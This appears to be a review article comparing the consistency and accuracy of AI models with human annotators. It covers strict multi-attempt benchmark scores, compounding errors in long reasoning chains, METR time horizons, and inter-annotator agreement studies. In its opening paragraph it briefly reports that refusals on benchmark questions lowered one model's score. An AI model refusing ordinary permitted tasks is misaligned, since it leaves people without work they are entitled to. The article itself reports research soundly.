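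The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their strict scores, which require all 16 answers to be right, ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in accuracy grow on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. Part of that gap came from refusals, which count as failures and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4.4 points.

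As with GPT-4o's customer service tasks, how far the strict score falls below single-attempt accuracy depends on whether the mistakes are spread randomly or always fall on the same questions. A large gap does not by itself show that a model is erratic.

The top five models were right on about 97% of single attempts. If every answer were independent, they would get all 16 right 0.97¹⁶ = 61.4% of the time. If each model were always right or always wrong on a given question, its four attempts at that question would count as one, and the figure would be 0.97⁴ = 88.5%. The actual average was 85.8%, much closer to the second figure. The table shows the same comparison for individual models.

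| Model | One attempt right | All 16 right | Prediction if all 16 answers are independent | Prediction if attempts at a question always match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 76% |
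| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | under 1% | 22% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts, and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Almost all its errors must therefore have come from about 11 questions that it nearly always got wrong. Its strict score is what we would expect if almost all of those questions belonged to different families. In the terms used for annotators, its repeat consistency was close to perfect, and it was consistently wrong on about 2% of the questions.

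Weaker models were more erratic. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same two figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, so it often got a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Its strict score is close to the last column only because varying answers lowered the score roughly as much as failures in the same families raised it. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions a model got wrong all six times and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

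### What a failed question says about its family

A model that fails one question in a family usually succeeds on the other three. For each of the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score would have been 77.4%, slightly below its actual 80.5%.

Models also tend to fail the same question in a family. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, and failed the other three questions 11 times in total.

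Errors in the official answers probably explain few of the failures, although an official answer may be wrong when most models disagree with it. The researchers had checked this family of questions by hand for ambiguity and errors. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failed questions, and it judged only about 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct or defensible.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they get at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. That test is very lenient, because reading the colors on one sign correctly does not show that a model can read them on another, where the letters may overlap or the lighting may be worse. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never solved its 11 or so bad questions, so it seems more accurate to say that it can't answer those questions than that it answers them unreliably.

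### More reasoning, fewer slips

GPT-6.2 Astra was less consistent with low reasoning effort than with high. Its chance of solving a question at least once in four attempts was 97.9% at both settings. But at low effort, its chance of solving a question all four times fell from 97.5% to 90.7%, and its strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. So the extra reasoning removed random slips but did not help with the questions that the model could not solve.

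Gemini 3.6 Flash got 83.8% of single attempts right with high reasoning effort and 55.0% with no reasoning. In the 2024 entailment experiment, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token. A few lines of written reasoning might have prevented some of its errors on one-step items, although nobody has tested this on the same items.

Extra reasoning helped much less with images. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well with low effort as with high.

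About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon found nearly the same share (72%). The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to how models label text. The nine best models had strict scores between 83% and 97% on families without images, and between 64% and 89% on families with images.

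### People had one attempt

Kelly and colleagues also tested people, but less thoroughly than they tested the models. Four people answered each original question, using pen and paper but no calculator or web search. Nobody repeated a question or answered the variants, so the human strict score is unknown.

Individual people were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that made it into the test. Much of this increase probably comes from the selection. If all the questions were equally hard and each person had an 80.3% chance of getting any of them right, keeping only the questions that at least three of four people had solved would still raise the human score to about 88%. A new group of people would therefore probably score below 90.8% on the same 136 questions.

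Even so, 12 of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on single attempts. The models' scores cover the variants as well as the originals, but the top models scored about the same on both. Although the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and most people had solved, the best models made fewer mistakes than the average person.

People's strict score on these families could be at most about 90.8%, unless practice made them more accurate, because nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get one particular answer right. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4%, a difference well within the model's margin of error of 4.3 points. But people would reach 90.8% only if they always either solved a whole family or failed every question in it. If they repeated their mistakes on the same question but erred independently on different ones, their strict score would be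 0.908⁴, or 68%. If all their mistakes were random slips, it would be 0.908¹⁶, or 21%. Testing people several times on all four questions would show which of these estimates is closest.

People did better than models on some individual questions. All four people solved 86 of the 136 original questions, and at least one of the 18 models failed at least once on 60 of those 86. If anything, these 86 were slightly harder for the models than the originals that one person missed. The models got 89% of the 86 right, compared with 93% of those that one person missed.

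People and models were also least accurate on different skills. On the 315 candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbol tasks (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the final originals, the models were most accurate on mathematics and symbol tasks (98%) and least accurate on vision (83%). The two sets of questions differ, but the five models used to select questions showed the same order as the models in the final test when they answered all 315 candidates. Of the 19 narrower skills with enough questions to compare, people were worst at logical deduction. The models almost always got it right, but only two families in the final test covered it.

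## Long chains of inference and long texts

The best evidence that GPT-4 had a lead over crowd workers in 2024 was for inferences that took several steps, usually two or three. A proof, a computer program or a criminal investigation can take hundreds of steps. Most tests of long problems don't include people, so it is hard to tell whether models keep their lead at that length.

### How small errors add up

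The simplified formula for repeated attempts also applies to the steps of one problem. If someone gets each of N steps right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right is p^N.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 98.7% | 88% | 52% | 7% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
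| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Errors compound over a chain of steps, so small differences in accuracy become large. Accuracies of 98% and 99% per step would be nearly impossible to tell apart on a test of 100 one-step items, but over 50 steps they become 36% and 61%. But compounding does not change who is more accurate. If people had been better than GPT-4 at every step, with independent errors, they would also have been better at several steps in a row. Since people did better on one-step items and worse on multi-step ones, something else must have been involved, such as workers hurrying.

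Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, tested how well this formula describes five language models. They kept the type of task the same and raised the number of steps from 5 to 50. In one task, the models had to track seven variables as a list of instructions changed their values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, and the value of p that best fitted its results was 0.987. With that value, the formula predicts about 52% (0.987^50) at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%.

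The match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because the 55% comes from 40 trials, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the researchers had already used that result, along with the nine others, to estimate p. The other results are scattered around the formula's predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68% at 20 steps, where the formula gives 77%, and 80% at 25 steps, where it gives 72%.

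The formula p^N is too optimistic if steps get harder as the chain grows, for example because there is more to keep track of. Chapra and colleagues warn that it is too optimistic for a different reason, which is that one error spoils the steps that follow. But p^N already counts a chain as failed at its first error, so later errors can't reduce the chain's chance of success any further.

The formula is too pessimistic if the solver corrects some of its errors. If a model gets 98.7% of steps right and corrects half of its errors in time, its effective accuracy is 99.35% per step, and its success rate at 50 steps rises from 52% to 72%. The formula is also too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain chains. If per-step accuracy is 98.0% in half of the chains and 99.4% in the other half, the average is still 98.7%, but about 55% of 50-step chains succeed instead of 52%.

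The formula fails in both directions on the other two tasks. On one, which involved rotating and rearranging a three-by-three grid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% at 10 steps, where the fitted formula gives 48%, and 10% at 50 steps, where it gives under 3%. Luck may explain some of the successes at higher step counts, since 21% of the model's correct answers on this task followed incorrect working.

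The third task concerned alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new relationship could imply others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35% of problems at 5 steps but only 5% at 10, a much steeper drop than a constant error rate would produce. The other four models solved nothing beyond 5 steps. When the prompt included numbered position markers for the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4 of 20 problems at 15 steps, compared with none under the original prompt, so some of the failures may have come from losing track of the agents.

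None of the five models was a specialized reasoning model, and nobody gave the tasks to people.

### Deductions of controlled depth

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2026, but again no people. The models had to decide whether a program written in Prolog, a language made of facts and rules, proves a given statement, such as that Alice may access the HR portal. In one example, an employee may access a system if they are approved for it and have completed security training. Approval requires the employee to be verified, which requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity.

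The depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of rules. A generator built 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, with only one rule for each conclusion, so the models never had to choose between ways to prove a conclusion. Every program came with one provable statement and one that could not be proved because a single fact had been altered, so guessing would get 50% right at every depth.

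All the models started near 100% accuracy, but most were close to 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20.

A typical proof at depth 20 has to establish about 4,300 separate statements, because most rules have more than one condition and each condition needs its own proof, so the proof branches. If errors are independent, a solver would need an error rate below about one in 6,100 statements to complete half of these proofs without a mistake. GPT-5.5's decline therefore does not show that it can't follow a 20-step argument. No person could hold 4,300 statements in mind either, but an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these problems in about half a second.

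Deeper problems also had much longer texts, from about 130 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, which were about 2,600 tokens long. At depth 0, where the answer only requires looking up a fact, accuracy was 86%, compared with 99% for the short programs. At depth 10 it was 68%. So accuracy fell by about 14 points because of the longer text and by about 17 more because of the extra depth. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were not among the four, so their declines could have a different mix of causes.

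As the problems grew, many models more often answered that the statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. It identified the missing fact in only 11% of those 91 correct answers. GPT-5.5 identified it in 34 of its 84 correct "unprovable" answers, although the researchers could see only a summary of its reasoning. A model that answers "unprovable" by default could still be highly consistent across repeated runs.

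### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both scored close to zero on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers, who did not test people, concluded that the models had a basic limit in their reasoning.

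One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move within an output limit. At 64,000 tokens, a 15-disk solution would have less than two tokens per move. When asked for a short program that printed the moves instead, several models could write one. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because they required six or more pairs of people to cross in a boat that held three, with restrictions on who could be left together. The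 Apple researchers had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but both objections are sound.

Token limits and unsolvable puzzles do not explain all the failures. In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river crossings, and the model they tested handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still had trouble at around eight disks, even though eight disks take only 255 moves, which leaves about 250 tokens for each move.

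Compounding errors could produce much of that pattern. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time would solve 53% of six-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of nine-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Compounding does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong within a few moves on an 11-move river crossing when it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

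### The same detective cases for people and models

*Watson & Holmes* gave people and models the same long problems. Its 11 cases come from a detective board game and average 2,900 words. The publisher does not distribute the texts online, so the models had probably not seen them in training.

Each case began with an introduction, a few questions and a list of places to visit. Each visit revealed more text, and the player then answered all the questions again. An automatic grader gave each answer from 0 to 3 points, and it agreed with human graders almost as often as they agreed with each other. The overall score was the average of the mean score across all stages of the case and the score at the end.

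| | Mean across all stages | At the end | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five students | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |

GPT-5's lead over the best student came mostly from its early answers. With all the evidence available, the two were 0.11 points apart, a difference too small to mean much with 37 questions.

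GPT-5 was ahead of the average student after reading only the introduction. Its early lead was larger on questions that depended more on induction, or generalizing from observations. The researchers describe its successful answers as bold guesses that combined several slight clues. This explanation is tentative, because another version of GPT-5 rated how much induction each question needed, and the result was significant only at the 90% level. The students may also have put little effort into early guesses, since they earned an hourly wage and only the top scorer on each case got a bonus.

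Both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did worse relative to the students on longer cases, although the longest case had only about 4,000 words, far less than either model can accept. The evidence was stronger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5. There were only 11 cases, so something else the longer ones had in common could also be responsible. The setup may also have contributed, since the models started afresh at every stage, with the full text but none of their earlier answers, while the students could keep notes and remember what they had already worked out.

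Sanyal and colleagues had suggested the opposite in 2024: that GPT-4 beat crowd workers partly because it handled long passages better. Both findings could be right, because the passages in the 2024 study were much shorter than these cases and the crowd workers earned more by rushing. The students had no such incentive and typically spent an hour on each case. The 2024 result may therefore show that models have an advantage over hurried readers, and a careful reader with notes could reduce that advantage on longer texts.

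### Longer tasks and higher success rates

The nonprofit METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people take to finish tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less often than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

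On METR's tasks, models can write out their reasoning and work in many steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeds on 50% of questions that take people only about three minutes. GPT-4 also had to answer without written reasoning in the 2024 entailment experiment.

A model that fails half the time is of limited use as an annotator, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put the 80% horizon at a little over one hour. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

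Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. The table extends that curve to higher success rates and compares it with p^N, which assumes that the model makes errors at a constant rate for every minute of human work.

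| Required success rate | GPT-5, logistic curve | Same 50% horizon, constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | about 9 min | 21 min |
| 95% | about 4 min | 10 min |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | 2 min |

The last three rows for GPT-5 are extrapolations, but the measured 80% horizon is also well below what a constant error rate would give. Tasks that take people equally long probably vary widely in difficulty for the model, which fails some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

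Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI only unevenly. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot.

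METR timed people, but a model's horizon does not show whether they are more reliable than the model. According to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), METR averages the times of successful human attempts and leaves out the failures. A "two-hour task" therefore took two hours on average for the people who finished it, and others may have failed. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A fairer comparison would also calculate the task length at which skilled people fail 20% of the time.

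Horizons may also be much shorter in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capabilities rather than taking them from METR's measurements. He also discusses the objection that real work can include impossible tasks.

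METR's newest tests include some tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

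## Text annotation on clear and ambiguous items

Researchers now give models a lot of labeling work that may have no correct answer, such as deciding whether a political speech contains "emotive rhetoric." Careful readers can apply the same definition and still disagree. This differs from a long deduction, which has a correct answer even if nobody can find it.

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT matched a reference set of human labels more often than crowd workers did. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that when a model and a reference label differ in such comparisons, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may support both answers. They therefore compared annotators with each other instead of with an answer key.

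### Fourteen tasks from political science

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes/no task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts at random for each task. Thirteen models and the three researchers, who are PhD students, labeled the texts. The models and researchers used the same written instructions, called a codebook. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have taken part.

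The three people agreed well on some tasks and hardly at all on others:

| What the annotators looked for | How often two people agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The alpha for commercial issues is low partly because fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", so two people would often agree by chance. On emotive rhetoric, the researchers agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

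In the seven tasks with the higher alphas, agreement among the people averaged 0.61, and their agreement with 12 of the 13 models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, agreement among the people averaged only 0.28, and their agreement with the same 12 models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The exception was Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024.

On the harder tasks, these models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. We would expect this if the models made fewer random errors than people. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two people then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the better answer agrees with each person 80% of the time. However, a model that had learned a common human mistake could also agree with people this often, so the result does not show that the models were right.

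### The same texts divide people and models

To see where the disagreements occurred, the researchers set aside one of the three annotators and checked whether the other two agreed on a text. In the seven more reliable tasks, models matched that annotator about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but 66% when they didn't. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

With only two possible labels, a third person always breaks the tie between two who disagree. So models agreed with the majority of the three people on 66% of the texts that the people disagreed about, where random guessing would give 50%.

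The models also disagreed with each other more on texts where the human annotators disagreed. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the human annotators were unanimous and about 25% of the time when they disagreed. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed more labels on the texts where the human annotators disagreed.

However, ambiguity seems to have divided people more than it divided models. Combining these figures with the human agreement rates suggests that two models agreed on roughly 88% of texts in the more reliable tasks, compared with 87% for two people. In the less reliable tasks, two models agreed on roughly 85%, compared with 75% for two people.

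A further 165 crowd workers in the United States each labeled 20 texts from one task: the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. Two workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on the second set. The workers never saw the models' answers, so this is good evidence that disagreement among models can identify texts that people find ambiguous. But the workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did, perhaps because they had less training and less reason to pay attention.

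Some of the ambiguity came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote a more detailed codebook for the task about an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the human annotators rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human annotators. Two small models got worse, probably because the longer instructions were harder to follow. The human annotators had written the new codebook and had already labeled the same texts, which may explain part of their improvement but can't explain the models'.

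Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive people to recent models on quality alone. The human standard was fairly low, though, because the researchers had no practice round. A trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which could have made them easier for models to follow, but the main findings held for three studies that had their own detailed codebooks.

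### Rituals

*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts agreed with each other far more than models did when labeling 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. For six features, such as whether people sang or marched in unison, two experts labeled each description. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.57, while pairs of models averaged 0.23.

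Two of the seven models probably account for much of this gap. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reported nearly every feature as present, including more than 98% of those that were absent. An annotator who almost always says "yes" has a kappa close to zero with any other annotator. Perplexity Sonar, which searches the web, received the name of the ritual and details of the source, but not the description itself. The seven models form 21 pairs, 11 of which include at least one of these two. If all 11 had a kappa of zero, the other ten would average 0.23 × 21 / 10 = 0.48, fairly close to the experts' 0.57. The true figure for those ten is probably lower, since Sonar must have got some labels right.

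The task was also hard for the better models. On a larger set of 115 features, the best one had an average F1 of 0.41 against an expert's labels. Models did fairly well on features that a text mentions outright, such as dancing or a funeral, but badly on those that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. They marked more absent features as present when the text was longer, and half of the descriptions were longer than 653 words. They had only a short definition of each feature and no examples.

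The experts found some features hard too. Their kappa was 0.92 for singing in unison but only 0.25 for movement other than marching and dancing. Models tended to do worse on the features the experts disagreed on, although six features are too few to establish a pattern.

Goodall and colleagues also ran four models ten times on each item to see whether the labels a model gave more consistently were more often correct. Labels that a model gave in more than 90% of its runs were correct 81% of the time, compared with 68% for labels it gave in half of its runs or fewer. Consistency across runs was therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and for Llama 3.2 3B it was no evidence.

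### Five human labels per item

Professional annotators had much more preparation in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ten annotators tried about 50 items from each of seven datasets, and the organizers answered their questions about unclear rules and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labeled each of the 1,500 items per dataset.

The five people had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 across the six datasets where the measure applies. The researchers then added a model as a sixth annotator and recalculated kappa. The average fell to 0.54 with a model using a plain prompt, and to 0.59 with ANT-OR, a system of several cooperating model agents that improves its own prompts.

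These small drops understate the difference between the models and the people. Six annotators form 15 pairs, and ten of those pairs are still two people. If the correction for chance stays about the same, the kappa for six is two-thirds human–human agreement and one-third model–human agreement, so

model–human kappa ≈ 3 × (kappa for all six) − 2 × (kappa for the five people).

Agreement is about 0.41 for the plain model and 0.57 for ANT-OR, compared with 0.61 between people. On one image task, it is only about 0.08 for the plain model and 0.59 between people.

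The accuracy scores have the opposite problem of exaggerating the human lead. People averaged 88.9%, ANT-OR 74.7% and the plain model 59.9%. But a person's label counted as correct if at least one of the other four people had chosen it, while a model's label had to match at least two of the five people's. For example, if each person has a 30% chance of choosing a particular label, that label will count as correct 76% of the time when a person chooses it, but only 47% of the time when a model does. A model that labeled exactly as people do would therefore score lower than they did.

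### Why the studies differ

The political science tasks had two labels, and the people had no more guidance than the models. The tasks with professional annotators had up to 31 labels, and the annotators had practiced and asked questions first. The models received the revised guidelines, but the annotators may have learned things from practice that nobody wrote down. The experts on rituals also had years of background knowledge, which the texts often leave out.

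Newer models probably explain only part of the difference. Ke and colleagues used models from 2025, while Nakamura and colleagues included GPT-5.5 from 2026. But several small models from 2024 in the Nakamura study agreed with people about as well as the newest ones.

The choice of annotators also matters. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging behavior or evaluating things. Despite a semester of training, the students did not agree well. Models agreed best with an experienced linguist, and one trained on the task reached an F1 of 0.77. Models would look better in a study that compared them only with these students than in a study that compared them with experts who agree with each other.

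Readers often can't tell how good the human baseline was. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 language-technology papers and found that they often omit how the annotators were trained and how well they agreed. A model extracted these details from the papers, and it agreed slightly better with the final human labels (alpha of 0.606) than two people did with each other (0.585). However, people settled the final labels by discussing their disagreements, which should have removed many slips, so the model had a cleaner standard to match than the people did.

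### People who label the same items twice

Ambiguous texts also seem to make people change their own answers. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked German speakers fluent in English to label 96 comments as hateful or not, then asked them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated 74.5% of their labels, with a kappa of 0.49. People changed their own labels more often on comments where they disagreed with each other (a correlation of 0.62).

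Two people gave the same item different labels 35.8% of the time, and one person labeling the same item twice gave different labels 25.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals being unsure or inattentive rather than from settled differences of opinion.

Individual annotators repeated their own labels between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. Random answers to yes/no questions would match about half the time, so the annotator at 20.0% must have reversed most of their labels, perhaps by mixing up the two options. The majority vote was more consistent than the average annotator and stayed the same for 88.4% of the comments.

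Half of the comments appeared in the other language the second time, but this did not make people less consistent. Their consistency also did not clearly fall as the interval grew from two to eight weeks, although few people relabeled at each interval. Other researchers have found that consistency falls with time. But Abercrombie and colleagues found in their review that in most papers that make the interval clear, people relabeled items within a single session, when they may have remembered their answers.

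People are not necessarily more consistent on tasks that seem objective. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label the same items twice. The workers repeated 74.4% of their labels for offensive language, slightly more than for entailment. They were least consistent on sentiment (69.2%) and most consistent on deciding whether a phrase refers to something (80.5%).

### One reader and three Sumerian myths

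The study of Sumerian myths shows how hard it is to fairly compare a person's consistency over repeated readings with a model's. Shvets labeled each myth three times, and the kappa between readings was only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels and 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began. The models' kappas for labels were 0.50 to 0.85. But Shvets waited five weeks to ten months before rereading a myth, while each model did its ten runs at almost the same time. A person who relabeled a myth the same afternoon might also have repeated most of the labels.

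Shvets had invented the seven functions used as labels, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the changes. However, one reader, who was not randomly chosen, can't show that people in general have unstable labels and stable boundaries. Shvets also noticed that the functions tended to start one step earlier or later, and only then designed the test for it, which makes a chance pattern more likely to look meaningful.

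Shvets suggests that a large gap between stable boundaries and unstable labels could help identify human work, since people sometimes pass off a model's labels as their own. But on one myth, Google's Gemini had a gap of 0.291, almost the same as the human gap of 0.298. A person with stable labels could also be wrongly accused of using a model. Shvets describes the work as a case study and proposes testing a panel of readers.

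### Disagreement as information

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and sometimes because both have good reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues call the second case human label variation and use an extra round of annotation to separate it from error in entailment items. A majority vote treats both cases the same way. If 60% of people find a comment hateful, the vote produces the same label as if everybody did, and a model trained on that label cannot learn from it that people disagree about the comment.

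Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no single correct label. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches mention a threat. If 200 clearly do, 700 clearly don't and 100 are ambiguous, the researcher would report a range from 20%, counting none of the ambiguous speeches, to 30%, counting all of them.

The researcher can avoid reading all 1,000 speeches by having several models label them and using disagreement among the models as a sign of ambiguity. This misses texts on which all the models make the same mistake, so people also check a random sample and use it to correct the estimate. The method helps only if ambiguity is fairly rare. In the emotive rhetoric task, the three people split on about 70% of the texts. If all of those were ambiguous, the range would be 70 percentage points wide and almost useless.

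### The alternative annotator test

A team that wants to replace people with a model needs a rule for deciding when this is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that needs no answer key. It requires at least three people and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 labeled items. For categories, it works as follows:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, find what share of the remaining people the model matches, and what share the excluded person matches.
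2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the excluded person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the person's rate, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it may replace them.

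Suppose Ana, Cem and the model label a text "yes" and Ben labels it "no". If Ben is set aside, the model matches both Ana and Cem while Ben matches neither, so the model does better. If Ana is set aside, the model and Ana both match Cem but not Ben, so they tie.

Suppose that over 100 items the model does better than Ben on 11, worse on 9, and ties on 80. The model's rate is 91% and Ben's is 89%, a difference far too small to be significant without a margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the model's 91% only has to beat 79%, and the result is significant (p ≈ 0.004). Because the margin decides the outcome here, researchers should choose it before they see the data.

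Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, using four prompting methods. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one method.

The test assumes that the same people label all the items, which is uncommon in crowd work. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a model passes if they can be statistically confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the model passes only if it lowers alpha by less than 0.04.

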